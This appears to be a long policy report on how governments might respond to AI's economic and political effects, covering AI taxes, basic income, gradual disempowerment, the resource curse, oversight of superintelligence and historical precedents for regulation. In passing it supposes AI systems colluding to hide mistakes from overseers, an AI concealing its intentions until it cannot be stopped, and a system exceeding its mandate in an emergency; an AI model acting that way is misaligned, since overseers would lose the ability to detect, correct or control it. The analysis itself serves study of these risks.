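A government could tax AI use by charging for computing power or for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and both are fairly easy to count at a large data centre. But the tax would fall equally on a hospital using AI to treat more patients and an office using it to dismiss staff, and some firms would run models abroad or on their own computers. A profit tax avoids that problem but would currently raise little from Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter. A broad consumption tax reaches people who live on capital income when they spend it, wherever the AI company is based. It also takes money from people on benefits, so a government would have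 to raise benefits to protect them.

Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. A government could do something similar by holding shares in AI companies. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. But a 10% stake in Anthropic was worth about $175 billion at the end of its first day of trading, and if a fund paid out 4% of that each year, each of the roughly 270 million American adults would get $26. Paying each adult $12,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $81 trillion, about two and a half times the country's annual output. Public ownership could therefore replace wages only if the fund owned much of the economy, not just a few AI companies.

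Capital accounts give the shares directly to individuals. The US government already offers $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% return after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, which is not much protection for someone who can't find work. Anthropic would extend the accounts to adults, starting with those most exposed to AI, and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. According to Amodei, they can currently hold only index funds, which spread money across hundreds of large companies. Investors in AI companies might earn more, but they could also lose heavily in a crash. Anthropic admits that the accounts build up too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

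A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. It reaches people whom insurance misses, including graduates and carers, and nobody loses it by taking a job. An income of $12,000 for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of the economy. Amodei would pay for it by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to provide the money. If the economy grew 18% a year, it would double in just over four years, and the same payment would then cost a twentieth of it. Without such growth, the tax increases would be very large. Amodei thinks people need purpose as well as income, and a monthly payment can't supply purpose.

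### What could start within a year

All the larger measures need legislation, which Congress rarely passes quickly. Once Congress acted, existing agencies could run several of them within a year.

| Measure | Who could run it | What would hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tracking of job losses | Statistical agencies and states, as California already does | Little information on people who never get hired |
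| Longer unemployment benefits | State unemployment offices | Old computer systems |
| One-off cash payments | The tax agency | Finding people who don't file tax returns |
| Wage insurance | The Labor Department | The old scheme covered only workers who lost jobs to trade |
| Retention credits | The tax agency | Fraud checks |
| Higher capital gains tax | The tax agency | Owners may delay selling |

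Cash payments are the quickest form of aid. In 2020 Americans began to receive pandemic payments less than three weeks after Congress approved them. Some states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits, and those programs lost billions of dollars to improper payments. The former wage insurance scheme paid older workers half of the gap between their previous and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, but stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Officials know how to run it, so Congress would mainly have to extend it to people who had lost work to AI.

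A tax on computing power would take longer, because officials would first have to define what they were taxing and find out who owned it. A national investment fund would need managers, rules to keep politicians from directing its money, and years of contributions before it could pay a useful dividend. A permanent basic income could use the same payment systems as the pandemic cheques, but the government paid for those by borrowing, and a permanent income would need a lasting source of revenue.

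## Whether citizens keep influence when their work is not needed

A basic income could replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way without any AI seizing power. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and the owners had ordinary motives, such as cutting costs.

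### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. First, people influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Second, the systems can't run without people, so even rulers and employers who care little about the public have had to keep it fed, trained and willing to cooperate. This second pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI supplies the work, both kinds of influence weaken, since employers can ignore a strike by workers they don't need.

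A café serves customers because they have money, and most of them have it because they are paid to work. If AI does that work instead, businesses have less reason to make things for former workers. This can happen without any company wanting it. A firm whose managers check every AI decision may lose business to one whose managers don't, and young people have little reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon match.

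Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, military service and everyday cooperation. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this reliance pushed states to be more responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers who will follow orders. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons might carry out such an order, and AI surveillance could help the police break up a protest before it began. A leader who now needs the help of hundreds of thousands of people might then need only a few technicians.

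Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to organisms that spread from host to host. A belief that ruined its community tended to die out with it. This check on harmful beliefs disappears if AI can write, spread and respond to ideas without people. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

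In the milder outcome, people live well but have little say in how society is run. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, but this is the weakest step in their argument, because welfare, property rights and every attempt at reform would have to fail first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates these stages more carefully. People can depend on AI without losing their influence, and a loss of influence is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it.

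### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate markets and voters can replace governments, so one system might correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels of influence can also be used for harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly lobby for rules that let it replace more workers, and then have more money for lobbying.

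Attempts to protect people can also give the state more power over them. If workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 5%, their share of the tax bill would fall from three quarters to less than a tenth at the tax rates in the earlier example. The government could still support them by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but it would then have economic power over citizens who had little over it. Giving the state power to protect people from manipulative AI content carries a similar risk, because officials could use that power to suppress criticism.

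Competition between countries makes gradual disempowerment harder to stop, because a country that kept people in charge of its factories and army might become weaker than one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 is further evidence that the public will act. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections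 than the United States.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly or everywhere at once. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on people, when the danger is also hardest to see.

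### What oil states show

Some governments already live on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In their theory, which reverses the demand for "no taxation without representation", a ruler who doesn't need taxes can keep them low, buy off opponents and ignore calls for a say in government. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, applies this theory to states and companies that would earn their money from AI.

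*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to urge governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It exaggerates when it says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are much richer than they would be without oil, and their governments have spent heavily on public services. The evidence that oil harms political freedom is stronger than the evidence that it keeps people poor.

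*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed that evidence. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. An analysis combining 29 studies found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. One of the few experiments, with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, tested the tax link more directly. Villagers monitored officials more closely after a treatment that emphasised taxation, but not after one that emphasised windfall revenue.

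The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken the effects of other differences between countries for effects of oil. Using data back to 1800, they followed countries over time and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking control, in the 1970s, of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, support this explanation with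 better data on public finances. They found that the harm to democracy came through government revenue, not resource income as such.

That finding suggests that a government becomes independent of its citizens only when it receives the money itself. Heavy taxes on AI companies, or a large state investment fund, could have this effect even if they were meant to help people who had lost their wages. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this problem but give more power to their owners.

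The evidence is strongest for autocracies, where oil helps the regime survive. Ross found that studies of countries that were already democratic disagreed: some concluded that oil made democracies more stable, some found no such effect, and a few found that it helped rich democracies with strong institutions but damaged poorer or weaker ones. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, remains one. Even so, local studies in countries including Brazil, India and the United States found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office. In Brazil, a 10% increase in central government funding was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

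On this evidence, AI revenue is more likely to keep a dictator in power than to bring down a wealthy democracy. But oil states show only what happens when a government relies less on taxing its citizens. Saudi Arabia still needs people to serve in its army, run its ministries and teach its children. A government that could use AI for all of this would depend on its people far less than any oil state does.

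### The same shock under different institutions

The Black Death is a different kind of test, because it suddenly made workers more valuable. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, take the comparison from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The plague reached Europe in the 1340s and killed 30% to 50% of the population, and wages rose as workers became scarce. By their account, lords in eastern Europe used their power to cap pay, and serfdom grew stronger. Lords in the west did not, and workers' growing power weakened feudalism.

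England's rulers did try to hold wages at their old level, in 1349 and again by statute in 1351. They failed largely because landlords who needed workers outbid one another despite the law. So the difference depended less on what the lords wanted than on whether they could act together and keep peasants from leaving.

The Black Death made workers scarce and AI would make them less scarce, so the plague can't show what AI will do. But it does show that being needed isn't enough to give people power. In eastern Europe, scarcity gave lords a stronger reason to force peasants to work. If machines did the work, nobody would gain much from forced labour, and the danger would instead be that people are neglected.

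Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make institutions diverge again, especially if its abilities grow quickly and stay concentrated. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people have no internet access. A country with independent courts and honest elections might distribute the gains from AI widely, while a neighbour might use the same technology to control its people.

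### Votes, property and the interests of the powerful

Legal rights don't depend on usefulness. Pensioners keep the vote after they stop working, and in many rich democracies politicians hesitate to cut their benefits. This shows that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. However, pensioners live alongside workers, soldiers and officials whom the government needs, and many of those people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether the same protection would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

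British landowners lost influence without becoming poor, much as in Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome. After industry overtook farming as the main source of wealth, many kept their estates and their seats in the House of Lords, but in 1911 the Lords lost their veto over most laws. The precedent is only partial because the power went to other people, who lived under the same laws as the landowners.

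If citizens owned the machines, they would receive the profits directly, but it is less certain that they would control the companies. An adult with one 270-millionth of a national fund has almost no reason to study how its companies behave, a problem Olson described for voters. Separate accounts would at least keep politicians from controlling the money. A study of five former Soviet states, included in Ross's review, found that oil weakened public institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Owners would still need courts and police to enforce their claims.

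Powerful people have also shared power for reasons other than needing people's work. In 1867 a Conservative government gave the vote to many working men in British towns, partly to gain an advantage over the Liberals. Parties could still compete in this way in an automated economy as long as elections decided who governed. Whether the rich accept democracy also depends on how much they fear losing their property. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil helped democracy in unequal countries, particularly in Latin America, because governments could spend oil money on the poor without seizing the property of the rich. AI could reassure the rich in the same way if it made redistribution cheap. But it could also lower the cost of repression, which would give the rich less need to compromise.

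All these protections depend on someone enforcing election results and court rulings. In an established democracy, who controls the police and army may therefore matter more than who pays the taxes. A law requiring human officers to approve the use of force against citizens would preserve the officers' ability to refuse, but a leader could evade it by first replacing them with loyal ones.

### AI that speaks for people

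AI might also represent people better than they can represent themselves. A citizen doesn't have time to read every bill, but an AI delegate could read them all, explain how each would affect her and argue for her interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates, partly because such delegates could keep up with other AI systems.

A delegate can also change the values it is supposed to represent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use chatbots and argues that taking an AI's advice isn't necessarily a problem. The risk is that teams of people and AI could express values that differ systematically from those of people working alone, and still outcompete them by being more efficient. Important work could then drift away from what people want before AI does any of it independently. To prevent this, citizens would need some way to tell whether their delegates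 were representing them faithfully.

Citizens may be unable to keep their influence if AI thinks in ways people can't follow. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost tests this assumption by imagining a superintelligence with legal authority over one limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. In this scenario, people could suspend or abolish its role, and it would at least try to do its job.

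| Dimension | What it asks | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
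| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering arbitrarily, even if it never tries to? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government keep working if it fails? | Structural failure; better design might help |

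A structural failure in this sense comes from the gap in ability, so it would remain however engineers built the system. The most important distinction is between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that is beyond human understanding. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges still made the final decision, which they could do because COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical tool. Publishing its method would have solved much of the problem, but people might not understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if it were published.

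Rost also finds that separate safeguards could fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse them a second term. Each safeguard depends on politicians and their advisers being able to judge the bank's performance. If overseers couldn't judge a superintelligence's performance, they wouldn't know which questions to ask or when to impose a penalty.

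Courts and boards already supervise people who know far more than they do. Jurors can't do an engineer's calculations, but they can hear two engineers disagree and see which one struggles under questioning. Comparison can also reveal failures that experts have missed or hidden. In the early 1990s, hospital managers in Bristol could not judge a heart operation, but comparing the hospital's death rates with those at other English hospitals showed that something was wrong. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit. The information existed for years before anyone stopped the operations, so overseers must also be willing to act on what they learn.

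These examples suggest that people can oversee experts more able than themselves if they can recognise good results and have other experts who make different mistakes. Several AI systems could check one another in the same way, and Rost thinks this might keep one system's failure from bringing down the rest. But models trained on similar data may share faults, and if they worked together to hide a mistake, human overseers might not notice. Comparing death rates also works only when there are many patients and each failure does limited harm, so it would not help with a decision that society could make only once.

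Critics could object that Rost's conclusion is built into the method, because an AI that people can't understand is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but the finding on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI's reasoning is incomprehensible. Rost accepts that this failure would become an engineering problem if a superintelligence could explain its decisions in a form that people could check. The argument also concerns AI that governs people. A regulator that supervises an AI company doesn't have to justify the AI's right to rule, though it must understand enough to know when to intervene.

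Rost suggests limiting any AI authority to areas where people can judge the results. That limit would be hard to maintain. A legislature that saw the system manage one task well might reasonably give it another, and in an emergency the system might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Voters could support each step and still end up with a parliament that had little left to decide.

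## How institutions adapted before and whether AI can help them

Governments have learned to manage dangerous technologies before. Commercial aviation worldwide had one death per 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News, so the risk halved about every nine years. Makrehchi argues more broadly that societies eventually learned to govern all the disruptions he lists, from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet.

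This record is the best reason to expect that institutions can adapt to AI, but it is biased because it includes only shocks that people survived. Adapting to the printing press also took decades. How long adaptation takes and what people lose in the meantime matter as much as whether it happens.

### Factory law and social insurance

Britain's cotton mills employed about 20,000 apprentices in 1800, many of them orphans and often under ten years old, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. A law of 1802 limited their working day to 12 hours, but it relied on visits from local magistrates and clergymen, who often knew the mill owners. Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the law, was one of the few who kept registering.

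Britain appointed its first salaried factory inspectors in 1833, after campaigners had compared child workers to slaves and official inquiries had described their mistreatment in detail. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that there were only four inspectors for 4,000 mills, so many owners evaded the rules. Parliament required owners to fence off dangerous machinery in 1844 and extended the law well beyond textiles in 1867. In 1897, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* records, injured workers gained the right to claim compensation without proving that their employer was at fault, 95 years after the first factory act of 1802.

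Innes points out that even the weak law of 1802 let later reformers argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to decide how far to go. California's disclosure law might help advocates of stricter AI rules in the same way.

Social insurance took even longer. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1884, and accident and old-age insurance soon after. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to keep workers productive and head off socialism, according to the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*. Germany did not add unemployment insurance until 1927. Britain's act of 1911 gave industrial workers health insurance but excluded their wives and children, and it covered unemployment only in certain industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *National Insurance Act*.

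*Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) gives an idea of how much harm the delay did by comparing Prussian blue-collar workers with public servants, whose access to health care did not change in 1884. By 1900, the insurance had reduced deaths among the blue-collar workers by 6.2% to 11.4%. Most of the improvement came from fewer infectious diseases, probably because doctors taught poor families about hygiene. The same insurance in 1850 would have saved fewer lives, since doctors didn't yet know that germs spread disease. Delaying a reform therefore does less harm while the knowledge it depends on is still missing.

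Economists disagree about how far wages lagged behind output during the Industrial Revolution. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. With newer data, *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) found a smaller gap and little change in labour's share of national income. Profits gained share mainly at landowners' expense. Neither economist blames slow lawmaking for the gap. In Allen's model, wages caught up once enough had been invested to make full use of the new technology.

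### Aviation safety

In the United States, the airline industry asked for regulation because it believed fear of accidents was holding it back. Congress responded in 1926 with a law on licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Air traffic control then fell behind. Milner and Garonzik (1983), in *FAA’s Silver Anniversary*, recount that experts recommended radar and other modern equipment in 1948, and the government adopted the plan a year later. But the Korean War took priority, and officials then repeatedly cut the aviation agency's budget. By 1955 the agency had no more staff than in 1947, although passenger traffic had doubled since 1949.

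Small aircraft had 65 midair collisions in the five years before 1955, and the public hardly noticed. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Annual funding for modernisation more than tripled from $5 million within a year and reached 25 times the original figure a year later. Congress took longer to reorganise the regulator. After three more collisions that killed 61 people, a senator introduced a bill on May 21, 1958, and the president signed it three months later. The law created an independent agency whose head nobody else in the executive branch could overrule on safety.

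Even a strong regulator can ignore a warning. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) from the NTSB, the independent board that investigates accidents. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route after a near miss at the same place in 2013, and that the agency declined. The FAA had more than a decade to act on that advice before the collision, and the legal power to do so.

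### Emergencies in 2008 and 2020

Governments can act within days when they already have the powers they need. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a 1932 law. Three days later the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, using a reserve that Congress had set up in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. Congress did not approve a $700 billion rescue until October 3, after the House of Representatives had voted it down once. The main law meant to prevent another crisis passed in July 2010, and regulators spent years writing its detailed rules.

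The Federal Reserve had the power from 1994 to ban unfair mortgage lending by all kinds of lender, but it issued broad rules only in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The United States went on to lose almost 9 million jobs. Congress responded to the emergency lending in 2010 by barring the Federal Reserve from using it to rescue a single company again. Governments can lose emergency powers if they use them in ways the public considers unfair, which is one reason to put clear limits on any power to shut down AI models.

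The response to COVID-19 was uneven. A 2004 law let the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorise medicines quickly in an emergency, and the government agreed to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Americans received the first authorised vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, whereas most earlier vaccines had taken years. Testing went badly because the kits that federal scientists sent out in early February 2020 were faulty, and emergency rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. An international review later called February 2020 "a lost month", as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) notes. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that more than 30,000 fewer Americans would have died by early May if restrictions had begun one week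 earlier.

### What a fast response needs

These emergencies suggest that governments respond quickly when the shock is visible but survivable and they already have legal powers, measurements that people trust, and money they can spend immediately.

| Condition | Financial crisis, 2008 | COVID-19, 2020 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Emergency lending | Emergency authorisation of medicines | Export controls, but little power over training |
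| Measurements | Market prices, but poor data on who owed what | Too few tests at first | Uncertain, and largely under company control |
| Money | Central bank loans within a day | Large-scale aid once Congress voted | Small public budgets for testing |
| Shock | Lehman's failure | Hospitals filling up | Attack on Hugging Face, with limited harm |

AI only partly meets the legal condition, because the export controls that shut down two Anthropic models in June did not stop the company from training new ones. Money should be the easiest gap to fill, because testing costs much less than a bank rescue. Experienced staff are harder to find in an emergency, so a government would have to hire them beforehand.

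Measurement is the greatest weakness. In 2020 a positive COVID test meant roughly the same thing in every country, but there is no comparable test for whether AI research has become dangerously fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers. A trigger would help only if outsiders could tell when companies had reached it, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that would be difficult.

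### Whether a warning will come

Many people expect an AI accident to prompt new safety institutions, as the Grand Canyon collision did for aviation. There is a precedent in computing. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disrupted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, nobody had been monitoring for such an event, and the worm led to the first computer emergency response team.

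The attack on Hugging Face in July has had some effect of this kind on both companies and Congress. It had not led to a federal law by early December, five months later, but the 1958 law came nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

A simple calculation shows how far a society could rely on such warnings. Let w be the average number of survivable warnings a year, c the yearly rate of catastrophes, and L the number of years a government needs to respond effectively. If these rates stay constant, the chance that a warning comes first and the response arrives in time is:

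w ÷ (w + c) × e^(−cL)

Suppose there are nine warnings for every catastrophe, with w = 0.9 and c = 0.1. A government that responds in 26 months succeeds 72% of the time, while one that responds in a month succeeds 89% of the time. Responding even faster hardly helps, because one time in ten the catastrophe comes before any warning. If AI becomes more dangerous while the government is still responding, the slow government does even worse.

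Some dangers would also give much less warning than others. Criminals who misuse AI are likely to cause small disasters before large ones, but an AI that hid its intentions until nobody could stop it might give no such warning. Falling wages or the gradual loss of citizens' influence would involve no single event as obvious as a plane crash, and could go as unnoticed as the 65 small collisions. People can also get used to warnings. Thousands of aircraft came too close to helicopters near Reagan airport without a collision, which may have made the route seem safer than it was.

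### What can wait for better advice

If AI will soon be very capable, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is right to leave some problems until AI is safe and then ask it how to solve them. For example, if AI will soon be much better than people at finding drugs, a drug candidate that scientists find without it today will matter only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, though they want a few people to study it now.

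They argue that two kinds of problem can't wait: those that arise before AI can help, and those that people can solve only while an opportunity lasts. An attempt by a political leader or company head to seize control of a country is an example of the first kind. Such a person already has money, staff and authority, so they could succeed with much weaker AI than one capable of taking over by itself. Asking a later superintelligence to restore democracy would then be useless, because whoever had seized power would control it.

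Preparation therefore has to begin while almost everyone still opposes such a takeover. One step is to decide how AI should behave when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a model should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president requests something that may be unconstitutional. Developers and legislators can debate this publicly now, but a president who already relied on obedient AI would have little reason to allow that debate.

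Their example of a closing opportunity is a deal between the United States and China to share power and wealth, no matter who builds superintelligence first. While the race is undecided, a country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once the race is over, the winner has nothing to gain by sharing.

The deal might become impossible well before then. Suppose the winner would keep 80% and give the loser 20%, and that each country values a share by its square root, so that each extra gain matters less. Without a deal, the winner's result is worth 1 and the loser's 0. With one, they are worth about 0.89 and 0.45. If p is a country's own estimate of its chance of winning, it prefers the deal when:

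0.89p + 0.45(1 − p) > p

This holds if p is below about 81%. Two evenly matched rivals would both sign, but a country that became 90% sure of winning would refuse. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal, even if the race were actually close.

The hardest part is making the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is very difficult and suggest that AI could help, which leaves an essential part of the solution to future AI after all. Acting early can also lock in bad rules, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, for much of the preparation, little is lost if it turns out to be unnecessary. This argument is more convincing for training officials than for negotiating a treaty on how to divide the world's wealth.

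### AI in government offices

Governments have begun to use AI for their own work, with mixed results. In May 2025 the British government said its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and that the results nearly matched those of officials. It estimated that such tools could save civil servants 75,000 days of work a year.

In another British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time they save. When the Department for Business and Trade tested the same assistant on set tasks, users wrote emails and summaries faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no solid evidence that the assistant had made staff more productive.

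The FDA introduced a tool called Elsa in June 2025 to help review scientific documents and choose which factories to inspect first. One official said AI could cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. In July, CNN reported that employees had found invented studies in Elsa's answers. Some AI errors elsewhere were not caught as early. ProPublica found that an AI tool used to select contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte gave the government a partial refund for a report on welfare penalties that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

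Most of these tests used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so current tools may make fewer such mistakes. Regulators are also giving AI more important work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

Faster drafting shortens only part of the rulemaking process. Suppose a rule takes 18 months: 6 for analysis and drafting, and 12 for public comment, negotiation and legal review. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule still takes 12.6 months. That gain is useful, because if AI's abilities double every three months, they grow 18-fold during the delay instead of 64-fold. To go much faster, legislators would have to shorten public comment or legal review, which protect citizens from careless or unfair rules.

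### When everyone has the same tools

Companies, lobbyists and criminals can use AI too, and developers get the best models first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observed in March 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the strongest publicly available models. The paper recommends relaxing procurement rules, arranging secure access and training staff before a crisis. Even then, a regulator could not independently check a developer's reports if it depended on that developer's model, so it would need tools from several suppliers or its own.

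AI could quickly change lobbying. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it will let anyone command the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. Mass deception was already possible without AI. In 2017 an American regulator received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of those were easy to spot because they used identical text, whereas AI can word every comment differently. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that in 2025 opponents of limits on gas heaters used an AI-powered service to send more than 20,000 comments to Southern California's air quality agency. The board rejected the limits, though possibly for other reasons. A tool like Consult can sort such comments by theme, but it can't measure how many real people hold each view.

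Having the same AI tools does not put institutions on equal terms with the companies they regulate or the attackers they defend against. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records, and AI could help a small staff read all of them, which would reduce the advantage companies get from having more lawyers. Attackers still gain more from speed because they need nobody's approval. Persuasive AI may also lead officials to distrust all AI advice, including correct advice.

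Good advice helps only if the people in charge want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. A superintelligent adviser might have told the FAA to move the helicopter route near Reagan airport, but the agency's own working group had already recommended that.
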